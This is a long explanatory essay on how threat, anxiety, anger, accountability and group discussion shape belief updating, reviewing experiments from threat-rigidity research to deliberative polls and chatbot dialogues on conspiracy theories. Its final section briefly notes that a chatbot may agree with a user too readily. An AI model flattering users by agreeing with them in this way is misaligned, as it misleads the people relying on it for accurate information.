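In 1981, the organisational researchers Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed the threat-rigidity hypothesis, which holds that threat narrows attention and makes people fall back on familiar responses. *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Psych Safety's summary of their paper, describes a mechanism in which people take in less information, from fewer channels, and control passes to fewer people, higher up the hierarchy. A company whose sales collapse might cancel its market research, leave decisions to the chief executive and cut prices because that worked last time. Staw and colleagues thought that individuals, groups and organisations all react this way.

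For groups, the prediction depends on where members think the threat comes from. If they blame outsiders and expect to win, they should support their leaders, ignore unusual proposals and press dissenters to conform. If they blame themselves or expect to lose, cohesion should fall and dissent should appear. A political party under attack from its opponents might unite, while one that blames its own leader for a lost election might split. Since the hypothesis fits both outcomes, researchers need to find out whom a group blames before observing its behavior.

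Staw and colleagues also used the hypothesis to question groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's account of how close-knit groups make bad decisions. Every case Janis based his theory on involved an external threat, so the threat may have caused the bad decisions he attributed to cohesion. They cited an experiment in which making a group more cohesive did not worsen its decisions, contrary to Janis's prediction.

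They thought that rigidly keeping to a familiar response may be right when circumstances have changed only a little, but that it becomes dangerous when circumstances have changed so much that past experience no longer applies.

The evidence was fairly weak. Staw and colleagues collected no new data, and most of the experiments they reviewed on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. They acknowledged that their conclusions were more speculative than they would have liked, because researchers who studied stress in individuals, conformity in groups and crises in companies had meant overlapping but different things by "threat" and "control". Later work has not solved these problems. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed four decades of research and found that the theory had become popular, but that researchers who used it often departed from its core arguments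 and had done little to develop it. They ask researchers to clarify which kinds of threat make people rigid.

### Bad news under threat

If threat narrows attention to what people already think, threatened people should be slower to accept unwelcome information. Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, found the opposite. They used the belief-update task, which works as follows:

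1. A participant reads about an unpleasant event, such as card fraud, and estimates the chance that it will happen to her.
2. She sees how often it happens to people of similar age and background.
3. After going through 40 events, she estimates her chance of each one again.
4. The researchers count a figure as good news if it was lower than her first estimate and as bad news if it was higher, and compare how she responded to each kind.

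Suppose a woman puts her risk of burglary at 20 per cent and her risk of card fraud at 40 per cent, then learns that both risks are 30 per cent for people like her. If she later answers 23 for burglary and 33 for card fraud, she has moved 3 points towards the bad news and 7 towards the good. Many earlier studies had found this imbalance, which researchers usually call an optimism bias. The directional goal here is to believe that one is safe, and it has nothing to do with group loyalty.

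Garrett and colleagues randomly divided 35 volunteers in London into two groups. They told 19 volunteers to expect to give a speech on a surprise topic at the end of the session, on camera and in front of a panel of judges. These volunteers saw the room prepared for the panel and had 30 seconds to attempt six difficult math problems. The other 16 expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge, and attempted six easy problems. The threatened volunteers dreaded the speech throughout the task, although nobody had to give one in the end.

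The researchers scored how closely the size of each person's revisions followed the size of her errors. In the control group, revisions followed errors more closely when the news was good than when it was bad. The threatened group showed no clear difference, because their revisions followed bad news more closely than the controls' did and good news about as closely. The two groups remembered the figures equally well, so memory doesn't explain the result. Volunteers whose anxiety and skin conductance (a measure of sweating) rose most also tended to respond most to bad news, but the stress hormone cortisol showed no such link.

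The score is a correlation, so it measures how consistently people adjusted rather than how far they moved. Someone who always moves a tenth of the way towards the true figure and someone who always moves nine-tenths of the way would both score a perfect 1. Threatened volunteers adjusted more consistently to bad news, but they did not necessarily move further.

In a second experiment, 28 firefighters in Colorado did the task online at their stations between emergency calls. Those who reported more anxiety had a smaller optimism bias, with a correlation of −0.51, but in a sample this small the true correlation could plausibly be anything from about −0.17 to −0.74. The experiment also did not manipulate anxiety, so the firefighters' temperament or the week they had just had could explain both their anxiety and their answers.

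Better evidence comes from a game in which the researchers knew exactly how strong the evidence was. In *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* (Globig, Witte and colleagues, 2021), participants watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt. In each round the objects came from one of two equally likely factories. One produced 60 per cent televisions and the other 60 per cent telephones. Participants watched for as long as they liked, then said which factory they were in, and earned points for a correct answer. They also won points for being in one factory and lost points for being in the other, whatever they answered. They therefore had a reason to hope they were in a particular factory, but gained nothing by saying so if they didn't believe it.

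Globig and colleagues used the threat of a speech again and analysed the answers of 83 people. The control group identified the factory correctly in 80 per cent of rounds when they were in the one they wanted and 72 per cent when they weren't. Threatened participants were correct in 76 and 77 per cent, respectively. The researchers' statistical model suggested that threatened people gave each unwelcome object more weight, which in Bayesian terms is a change in the likelihood ratio. Threat did not seem to change the prior, which is how likely people thought the worse factory was at the start.

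The two success rates averaged about the same in both groups, at 76 and 76.5 per cent. Threat removed a bias towards the welcome conclusion without making people more accurate overall, because they made more mistakes in the good factory and fewer in the bad one. This shift could still be useful when missing a danger does more harm than a false alarm. But we can't infer from a smaller bias that people had begun to care more about accuracy.

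### The pandemic as a natural experiment

The Covid pandemic let researchers study a larger and longer threat than a speech. In *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues (2025) compared 123 people in France who did the belief-update task at four times. The optimism bias was present in October 2019, absent during the first lockdown in spring 2020 and in May 2021, and had returned by June 2022.

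The bias disappeared for a different reason than in London. People tested during the pandemic responded less to good news, while their response to bad news did not change significantly. The reason matters for accuracy. Suppose someone normally moves her beliefs half of the way towards good news and three-tenths of the way towards bad news. If threat makes her move half of the way towards bad news too, her bias disappears and her beliefs end up closer to the evidence. If threat instead makes her move only three-tenths of the way towards good news, her bias also disappears, but she is harder to reassure and learns less than before.

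Khalid and colleagues could not randomly assign people to experience the pandemic, and their groups also differed in how they were tested, online during the pandemic and in the laboratory before and after it. They found the same change in 28 people tested in 2019 and again during lockdown, which rules out differences between individuals as the explanation. But these people had done the task before, so practice may have affected their results. The researchers also didn't measure stress at the time, so they could not establish that fear caused the change.

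In *Large environmental changes reduce valence-dependent belief updating*, Beron, Solovey and colleagues (2024) tested 388 people in Buenos Aires in April 2020, soon after Argentina began a strict quarantine. Participants estimated 24 facts about Covid, such as the percentage of cases that needed a ventilator, and then saw the true figures. They revised their estimates by almost exactly the same amount after good news as after bad. However, the study had no comparison group from outside the quarantine, and many of the questions were about the country rather than the participant's own future, so people may never have had an optimism bias about those facts.

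Current anxiety also made no detectable difference to how people in Buenos Aires updated, although it should have if anxiety removes the bias. People who were anxious by temperament responded somewhat more to good news than to bad. Beron and colleagues suggest that such people expect the worst and are relieved to hear otherwise. Karnick (2022), in *Assessing the effect of negative mood states on valence-dependent belief updating*, found that putting people in a sad mood also reduced the bias, so reducing it may not require a threat.

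### Statistical doubts about the task

In *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued that the optimism bias in this task is a statistical artefact. They found no evidence of the bias in five experiments once they compared people's revisions with what Bayes' rule required.

Part of their argument is that a person may have good reason to think her own risk differs from the average. Suppose she lives on the fifth floor and puts her risk of burglary at 10 per cent, but believes the average is 40 per cent. If she then learns that the average is 30 per cent, that is good news, because burglary is rarer than she thought. But it counts as bad news in the task, because 30 is higher than her own estimate of 10.

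Under Bayes' rule, she should lower her estimate from 10 per cent to about 7. She put her own odds of being burgled at 1 to 9 and the average person's at 2 to 3, so she believed hers were one-sixth of the average. The true average odds are 3 to 7, and one-sixth of that is 1 to 14, or about 7 per cent. But the researchers would record that she had heard bad news and moved away from it, so she would seem to be in denial even though she had reasoned perfectly.

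In their reply, *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, Garrett and Sharot (2017) said that this mistake affects few answers and that the bias remained in two earlier studies that corrected it. Shah and colleagues had also simulated people who mostly thought they were safer than average, but Garrett and Sharot found that real participants' estimates of their own odds averaged 1.12 times the odds they gave for other people. Rational people with a ratio near 1 shouldn't appear biased in either direction. However, when Garrett and Sharot later ran the task with everyday events that participants considered neutral, such as buying laundry detergent, the two ways of classifying answers disagreed in 25 per cent of cases, which is more than a few.

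The choice of events can also create a bias. If the true figure is 20 per cent, a person can overestimate it by up to 80 points but underestimate it by no more than 20. Overestimates therefore tend to need larger corrections, and for an unpleasant event a downward correction is good news. Garrett and Sharot simulated participants who answered at random. When most of the events were rare, every simulated experiment showed a bias. When the true figures were balanced around the middle of the scale, only 5 per cent of the experiments did. They used this to discount some of Shah and colleagues' results, but it also shows that the task can easily produce a bias from random answers.

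Pleasant events should provide a useful test, because a higher likelihood of a pleasant event is good news. Garrett and Sharot found that people also responded more to good news about pleasant events. However, in *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, healthy participants showed this bias for unpleasant events but not for pleasant ones.

Researchers also disagree about neutral events, which nobody has reason to hope for or fear. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, tested 300 people and found what looked like an optimism bias for such events. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, found none in a new sample of 100. They also reanalysed Burton and colleagues' data, adding a fourth experiment, and reported that the effect did not hold up. That conclusion is too strong, because one of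 the four methods in their table gave a clear effect in the combined data (p = 0.001) and the other three fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.06 or 0.07).

It is therefore still uncertain whether people ordinarily favour good news in this task. The comparison between threatened and unthreatened volunteers is more reliable, since an artefact should affect two randomly assigned groups equally. But the threatened group in London gave lower first estimates for the events on which they later received good news, so an artefact could have affected the groups differently. The groups still differed in how much they favoured good news after Garrett and colleagues adjusted for these first estimates. The factory game avoids most of these problems because everyone knew the prior odds and nobody had private knowledge about their own case.

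### Anxiety and the search for information

A threatened person may be anxious, angry or both, and political psychologists have found that these emotions affect reasoning differently. In *Affective Intelligence and Political Judgment* (2000), Marcus, Neuman and MacKuen proposed that people rely on habits, including party loyalty, while things seem normal, but stop relying on them and look for information when anxiety signals that something is wrong. This is nearly the reverse of threat rigidity. Marcus and colleagues drew on American election surveys, in which voters who felt anxious about their own party's candidate relied less on party and more on policies and personal qualities when choosing whom to support.

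Surveys can't easily show that the anxiety came first. Ladd and Lenz (2008) argued in *Reassessing the Role of Anxiety in Vote Choice* that voters who have already turned against their own party's candidate may say that he makes them anxious. Such voters would also be less likely to follow their party, even if anxiety had no effect on how they thought.

In one experiment in *Anxious Politics* (2015), Albertson and Gadarian made some people anxious by asking them to write down what worried them about immigration, then let everyone browse a set of news stories. Anxious people looked for information, but they were drawn to threatening stories and were more likely to remember and agree with them. Anxiety may weaken a party's influence on people and still leave them with a distorted picture.

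The Argentine data fit this. Beron and colleagues found that more anxious people spent more time on news about Covid and considered it more important. Participants who followed the news more closely gave higher first estimates, but not more accurate ones.

Anxiety may also help explain when loyal supporters give in to the evidence. In *The Affective Tipping Point* (2010), Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson had people follow a simulated election campaign on a computer and choose a favourite among invented candidates. The researchers varied how much of the information about that favourite was unwelcome. People who saw a little unwelcome information rated their candidate more highly than people who saw none, but with larger amounts, ratings fell. The researchers called the point where ratings began to fall the affective tipping point, and found that anxiety rose as people approached it.

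The fall alone would not be evidence of motivated reasoning, because anyone with a strong prior belief needs a lot of contrary evidence to change their mind. The early rise is stronger evidence, since an unbiased person has little reason to like a candidate more after learning something bad about him. But the rise is also less certain than the fall, because it resembles the backfire effects that other researchers have struggled to reproduce. Anxiety and unwelcome information also increased together, so the experiment can't show that anxiety changed people's minds.

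### Anger

An anxious person is unsure what will happen, while an angry one usually thinks she knows who is to blame. Anger should therefore give her less reason to look for information and more reason to side with her group.

Weeks (2015) tested this in *Emotions, Partisanship, and Misperceptions*. He had people write about what made them angry or anxious about a political issue, then gave them false claims to read, with or without a correction. Without a correction, angry people's beliefs followed their party more closely. Anxious people sometimes relied less on their party and more on whatever they had just read, which would make them more accurate only if the information was true.

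Anger may also account for some of the loyalty that Staw and colleagues expected from groups under attack. Lambert and colleagues (2010), in *Rally Effects, Threat, and Attitude Change*, studied why Americans became more favourable to President George W. Bush when reminded of the attacks of September 11, 2001. They attributed the effect to anger rather than anxiety. This attribution is uncertain because the reminder arouses both emotions and the researchers had to separate them statistically.

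The same danger could therefore have opposite effects depending on how people talk about it. A flood may frighten residents into studying maps of high-risk areas. But if a politician persuades them that the other party neglected the flood defences, they may become angry and stop listening to anyone from that party.

### Threats to identity and self-affirmation

If Kahan is right that people dismiss evidence to protect their identity, they should judge it more fairly when something else makes them feel secure. Self-affirmation exercises are meant to provide that security. A participant typically chooses a value that matters to her, such as friendship or creativity, and writes a few sentences about why. A control participant writes about why a value unimportant to her might matter to someone else. The exercise doesn't involve the disputed issue, and prior beliefs would be the same in both groups,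 so if the exercise changes how people judge evidence, a motive to protect the self is a likely cause.

Early results were encouraging. In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (2000), Cohen, Aronson and Steele gave people evidence against their views on capital punishment. Those who had affirmed a value found it more persuasive than those who hadn't. In a further experiment on abortion, affirmed participants were more critical of a speaker who argued for their own side. This suggests that they hadn't simply become more agreeable after writing about something pleasant.

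In *Bridging the Partisan Divide*, Cohen, Sherman and colleagues (2007) then found that the affirmation exercise made Americans' views of a report criticising US foreign policy depend less on their politics. This happened only when the researchers had drawn attention to the issue's importance for participants' identity, and not when they had emphasised being rational. In negotiations over abortion policy, affirmed participants made more concessions, again only when their convictions were on their minds.

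Later tests of affirmation have mostly been disappointing. *The Roles of Information Deficits and Identity Threat in the Prevalence of Misperceptions* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2019) compared affirmation with showing people the facts in a graph. The graphs reduced false beliefs in all three experiments, but affirmation did not consistently make people more willing to accept unwelcome facts. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, 2022) brought together experiments by several independent teams. The teams used different exercises and measured different things, including factual beliefs, belief in conspiracies, policy attitudes and hostility to the other party, but they consistently found little effect.

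A defender of the theory could answer that the exercise failed to make people feel secure, or that an anonymous survey hadn't threatened them. Cohen and colleagues' finding about when affirmation works gives this answer some support. But if uncomfortable facts about politics don't threaten people enough for affirmation to help, identity threat also doesn't explain well why they reject those facts in other surveys. The success of the graphs suggests that many people held false beliefs because they lacked clear information.

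Some psychologists have looked for rigidity in particular political groups instead. In an adversarial collaboration, where researchers with opposing views design a study together, Bowes and colleagues (2025) tested how well 6,181 Americans updated their beliefs in response to evidence. Conservatives and people with extreme views were more rigid on some measures, but the differences were very small.

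### Does the distinction explain the findings?

In the main laboratory evidence, Garrett and Globig threatened volunteers with judges, a camera and sums they couldn't do, and the volunteers paid more attention to bad news. This threat was closer to identity threat than to harm, because it endangered the volunteers' standing in other people's eyes but not their safety or income. The result doesn't fit neatly with the idea that threats of harm make people attend to bad news and identity threats make them defensive.

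A more important difference between the experiments may be whether the evidence itself is the source of the threat. Believing a statistic about burglary would not have made the speech any worse, but accepting evidence against one's party's position is itself threatening. People may become defensive when the evidence is the source of the threat and more alert when the threat comes from elsewhere. This would explain why a judged speech can make people more responsive to bad news, whether or not embarrassment is a kind of harm.

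The labels "harm" and "identity" also make it easy to reason in circles. Covid threatened people's health, and in the United States beliefs about it became signs of political loyalty. If a frightened person listened to doctors, we could say she was responding to a threat of harm. If she dismissed them, we could say she was protecting her identity. Either label would only describe what she did, not explain it. The distinction is useful only if researchers classify the threat before they see the response.

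A single experiment could compare these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign partisans to four groups. The first would face no threat, the second would expect a mild electric shock, the third would expect to give a speech on a nonpolitical topic and be judged on it, and the fourth would read that supporters of their party are poor judges of evidence. All participants would then do Thaler's True News and Fake News task, which measures how much more people trust politically welcome messages than unwelcome ones. The table shows how each explanation predicts this gap would change under each threat, compared with the no-threat group.

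| Explanation | Shock | Judged speech | Criticism of the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat makes people rigid | Wider | Wider | Wider |
| Harm opens minds, identity threat closes them | Narrower | Wider | Wider |
| People resist only when the evidence is the threat | Narrower | Narrower | Wider |

The judged speech is the most informative condition, because the second and third explanations predict different results for it. The experiment would need to be much larger than Garrett and colleagues' study, which had groups of 19 and 16 people. Thaler's results imply that the standard deviation of individual gaps was about 18 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 3 points, a third of the average gap he found, researchers would need roughly 560 people in each group, or about 2,250 in all.

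The researchers should also measure anxiety and anger straight after the threat. Criticism of a party probably makes people angrier than the prospect of a shock does. If the partisan gap widened only among people who became angry, anger would explain the change better than the kind of threat would. To confirm this, the researchers could repeat the criticism in two versions, one written to make party supporters anxious and the other to make them angry.

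## Accountability to an audience and discussion in mixed groups

A councillor who has to explain her support for a new bypass at a meeting next week will probably read the traffic report with that meeting in mind. She may look for passages her audience will like if she expects a room full of bypass campaigners, but if she doesn't know what her questioners think, she may look for the weak points in her own case before they find them.

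Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's judgment to others. Publicity is a weaker condition, because people can state an opinion publicly under their own names without expecting to be asked for their reasons. Experiments on overattribution, the tendency to explain behavior by character and overlook situational pressures, show why the difference matters. According to Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, people overattribute less when they expect to justify their view, but more when they expect only to pass it on to someone who knows nothing about the subject. Such a listener can't object, so the speaker has little reason to look for objections.

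### When accountability helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it alone or make it worse. They concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn that they will have to justify a judgment before they form it, and if the audience:

1. has views they don't know,
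2. wants an accurate answer,
3. cares more about how they reached the answer than about which answer they give,
4. is reasonably well informed, and
5. has a legitimate reason to ask.

Several of these conditions rule out an easier way of coping. The councillor can't simply agree with people whose views she doesn't know, and she can't easily bluff people who have read the traffic report. If she hasn't yet taken a position, she has none to defend. Few real audiences meet all the conditions. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment, and that people also need to respect the audience.

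Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested two of the conditions, timing and the audience's views, with 325 participants. They asked for opinions on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some participants expected their answers to remain anonymous. Others expected to justify their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant. The researchers described this other participant as liberal or conservative, or gave no description. Half of each group wrote down their thoughts on each issue before stating a position, and the other half did so afterwards.

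The researchers scored these thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. A score of 1 meant the writer saw only one side of the issue, and a score of 3 meant the writer recognised at least two sides but didn't connect them. The researchers also scored each person's stated position from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more liberal positions.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Position, thoughts first | Position, position first |
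|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those who didn't know the audience's views thought in the most complex way, while those who knew them moved their own positions towards the audience's. Tetlock and colleagues had expected this conformity because agreeing with someone usually takes less work than preparing for an argument. Conformity is also a familiar problem in negotiations, where people who must answer to their own side find it harder to compromise.

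It is less clear whether these people changed their views or only what they said. The thoughts they wrote down also varied with the audience, even though the researchers had promised to keep them confidential. People expecting a liberal audience listed an average of 2.0 liberal thoughts and 0.5 conservative ones per issue, while those expecting a conservative audience listed 1.5 and 0.9. The audience therefore affected what people thought of as well as what they were willing to say. But someone preparing to talk to a conservative has reason to think of conservative arguments whether or not she accepts them. When the researchers accounted for the written thoughts, the audience's effect on stated positions shrank but didn't disappear.

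When people had already stated a position, expecting to defend it made them think in simpler terms, and their thinking was the simplest of any group. Changing their minds would have made them look weak or foolish, so they put their effort into finding reasons why they were right. People who expected to answer to nobody thought in about equally complex ways before and after taking a position, so commitment alone didn't cause the effect. Tetlock and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers put the most additional resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

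Thinking can become more complex without becoming more accurate, and a person who finds something to say for both sides of a settled question may end up further from the truth. The highest-scoring group in the table averaged only 2.05, which is below the score for clearly recognising two sides. Tetlock's earlier experiments are better evidence about accuracy. Accountability made people revise first impressions when later evidence contradicted them, and it reduced their overconfidence. In the same line of research, making a judgment more important increased overconfidence, so accountability seems to do more than make the judgment matter more.

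### Audiences at work

Most laboratory experiments hide from participants what their audience considers good reasoning. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that real employers usually make this clear. An analyst who knows that her manager likes a particular forecasting method can use it, even if it doesn't suit the problem, and then say that she followed best practice. Requiring people to explain how they reached a conclusion tends to improve judgment in the laboratory, but in a workplace like hers it may produce conformity.

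Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, found a similar problem among advertising professionals in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that would be acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Rathje and colleagues found a comparable result when they paid people to predict what their allies would like, but an employee's audience can also affect her career.

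Judging people by results gives an analyst a reason to abandon a poor method, but it may also reward luck and make her too anxious to think well. Patil and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged on their reasoning gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less willing to keep spending on a failing project. They suspect that part of this advantage came from how the researchers treated participants, since people judged on their reasoning usually had an interview in which to explain themselves, while people judged on results often got only a bonus. Even changing "justify your views" to "help us understand why you see things as you do" could affect how people respond.

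### Justifying a party or an opinion

What people expect to justify also affects how they reason. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014) asked Americans to rate their support for the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 from 1 to 7. The experiment's 15 conditions varied what participants read about the parties' support for the law and what they expected to justify. Some learned beforehand that they would have to justify their party affiliation, others learned that they would have to justify their opinion of the law, and the rest received neither instruction.

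Pate, He and colleagues (2026) summarise the human results in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* and found that the language models they tested did not reproduce them. People who expected to justify their party affiliation agreed with their party more than a control group that had read about the law without any party endorsement. Those who expected to justify their opinion gave about the same ratings as the control group, so the endorsements apparently had little influence on them.

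Participants were randomly assigned what they had to justify, so the groups should have been similar in whom they trusted, and differences in trust are a problem for ordinary party-cue designs. The instruction about party affiliation could still have reminded people of good reasons to trust their party, which would have led them to follow the party more closely without wanting a particular answer. The accuracy instruction is also hard to interpret because it asked people both to consider the information evenhandedly and to prepare a justification. Either request could have weakened the party's influence.

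Bolsen and Druckman (2015) used similar accuracy instructions in an experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes. Politicised information about the science reduced support for these technologies, and the instructions increased support among people who had read that information. This suggests the instructions can work on more than one topic. But greater support for fracking isn't necessarily more accurate, since people can accept the science and still oppose fracking because they value the landscape more than cheap gas.

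### One person in three settings

Suppose Rosa suspects that a local factory has poisoned the river. Most people who see her posts on a social network are friends who campaign against the factory. She knows what they think, and she may post before she has heard the factory's side. Few of them will ask for her reasons if she agrees with them. If new tests later clear the factory, she will have a public statement to defend.

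On a jury in a case against the factory, Rosa hears both sides before she has to take a position. She doesn't know at first what the other jurors think, and they will expect reasons from her. They have heard the same evidence, so they can tell if she misstates it. This is close to the situation that Lerner and Tetlock recommend. A show of hands at the start of the discussion would undo much of it, because Rosa would then know what the majority thought and would have committed herself to a verdict.

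If the town votes on whether to close the factory, Rosa marks her ballot alone. Like someone talking privately to a chatbot, she has no audience, so she can vote for what she believes without losing her friends' approval. But she also doesn't need to prepare a justification, and her one vote probably won't decide the result, so she has little reason to examine her belief. If she has spent the past year reading her friends' posts, her loyalty to them may already have shaped it.

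### Groups of like-minded people

When people who already agree discuss an issue, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of their original view. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this the law of group polarisation. According to *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021), he proposes two causes. Group members hear mostly arguments for their own side, and they compare themselves with one another and feel pressure to keep up.

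An invented example shows that sharing an unbalanced set of arguments can be enough to make people more certain. Suppose there are six arguments against the bypass and six for it, and each multiplies the odds in favour of its side by 1.5. Five opponents start from even odds, and each knows three arguments against and one for. Each therefore puts the odds that the bypass is a bad idea at 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69 per cent. Together they know all six arguments against but only one for, since each knows the same one. Once they have shared everything, the odds rise to 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 to 1, and each opponent is 88 per cent sure.

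The five mistakenly treated their friends' arguments as a fair sample of all the arguments, though none of them wanted a particular answer. If they had met five supporters who knew all six arguments in favour, everyone could have heard all twelve and ended at 50 per cent. A mixed group can therefore bring opponents closer without making anyone care more about accuracy.

The pressure to keep up with a group is harder to explain as honest reasoning. If someone exaggerates her opposition so that her friends won't think she is half-hearted, she is responding to an audience whose views she knows.

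### America in One Room

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to avoid these problems. Organisers recruit a random sample of the public and survey their opinions. They then bring them together, give them balanced briefing materials and assign them at random to small groups. Trained moderators make sure each group discusses arguments on both sides, and panels of opposing experts answer its questions. Participants don't vote or try to reach agreement. They give their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire, so they can change their minds without telling the group.

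Fishkin and colleagues organised one of these events, America in One Room, in Dallas in September 2019. It brought together 526 registered voters, who met in groups of about 13 over a long weekend. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions at about the same times but stayed at home and received no materials. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The researchers classified 26 as extremely polarised because many Democrats and Republicans held the strongest possible opinions on opposite sides.

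The table gives average ratings for four of the 26, before and after the weekend.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Continue protection for people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
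| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, and Democratic support for the savings bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Compared with the control group, the parties came significantly closer together on 19 of the 26 proposals. On another, a trade agreement, the distance between them didn't shrink significantly, but both ended up in favour.

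Across all 26 proposals, the average gap between the parties fell by a little under a quarter, from 3.9 points to 3.0. It fell by about a third on immigration but only by 9 per cent on the environment. Participants also rated the other party more warmly. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while ratings in the control group hardly changed.

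Fishkin and colleagues emphasise that people who started at 0 or 10 became more moderate on all 26 proposals. This is partly inevitable, because someone who first answers 10 can only stay there or go down. The comparison with the control group is better evidence, because people at the extremes there faced the same limit, and the deliberators still moderated more than they did on all 26.

### What the weekend changed

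Fishkin and colleagues think the event encouraged accuracy goals, because participants had to discuss their reasons and felt that their views mattered, since each was one of 13 people in a group rather than one of millions of voters. But the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of hearing new arguments, which could change opinions in the same way, as in the bypass example. The researchers cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. This suggests that discussion matters, although people may also learn more from a conversation than from a booklet they barely read.

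They also argue that information alone may backfire among partisans, but attempts to replicate the backfire effect have mostly failed.

Most of the questions were about what the government should do, so they had no correct answers that could be used to check whether opinions had become more accurate. The questionnaires were confidential, which makes it less likely that people were going along with their group. But participants had just spent four days as the organisers' guests and could probably guess that the organisers hoped their views would become more moderate.

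Self-selection is another problem. Both groups came from the same national panel and started with similar feelings about the other party, but the deliberators had agreed to spend a long weekend in Dallas discussing politics with strangers. People who accept such an invitation may be easier to persuade than those who would refuse it. The control group shows that opinions didn't shift across the country that month, but not how less willing people would have reacted to the same weekend.

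The organisers also chose the proposals and decided what counted as balance. The briefing materials didn't simply favour the left, although a critic might suspect them because opinion became more favourable to immigrants or refugees on all five polarised immigration proposals. Experts with opposing views had checked the materials, and Democrats moved away from several expensive proposals of their own party. More than 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group, but participants couldn't easily tell whether the materials had left out a good argument.

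Many of the changes in opinion didn't last. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that participants eventually returned to their old views but became more likely to take part in civic life. Fishkin and colleagues also say that some effects faded, but that participants' voting intentions still differed from the control group's by a large margin more than a year later. Back among their usual news and friends, participants would again have heard mostly one side and faced an audience whose views they knew. Some may also never have been fully persuaded.

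An essay in Democracy Journal discusses how to extend the exercise from 500 people to 300 million. Even with an event of this size every weekend, including everyone would take about 11,000 years. Fishkin and colleagues suggest online discussions with automated moderators, which would save on travel and hotels. Organisers can also publish a panel's conclusions, as they might with citizens' panels on AI, but people who only read the conclusions would not have to justify their own opinions to the panel's members.

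## How AI chatbots and feeds change these conditions

Rosa, who suspects the local factory of poisoning the river, can ask a chatbot about it. Her friends won't see the question, so she can express a doubt without losing their approval. In seconds, she can also get an answer that might have taken her a day to find in the test reports. In terms of the earlier models, a chatbot lowers the effort of checking, e, and may lower the weight of loyalty, b. But it may also agree with her too readily. On her social network, an algorithm decides which of her friends' posts she sees first.

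### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a demanding test of whether a chatbot's evidence can change minds, because psychologists have often assumed that people believe them to satisfy some need. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then gave some participants evidence against their theory in a three-round conversation, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still there two months later.

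In 2026, *Science* warned readers about the data in Costello and colleagues' paper, which it had published in 2024. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan wrote that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues' corrected data cover 2,044 believers, down from 2,190, and the reduction in belief is still about 20 per cent. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Brendan Nyhan, who first reported the backfire effect with Reifler, has reproduced the result with his students in two independent experiments.

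Similar conversations have also weakened beliefs more closely tied to a group. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Their confidence in those claims fell, especially among the strongest election deniers. Arguments tailored to a person's values worked no better than those tailored to the person's claims. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, a study of 1,224 participants, found that people who started with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to view them more favourably.

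If people held these beliefs mainly to keep their standing in a group, we wouldn't expect a few minutes of facts to weaken them. But participants answered in private, and someone can report less confidence in a belief on a survey and still repeat it to her friends.

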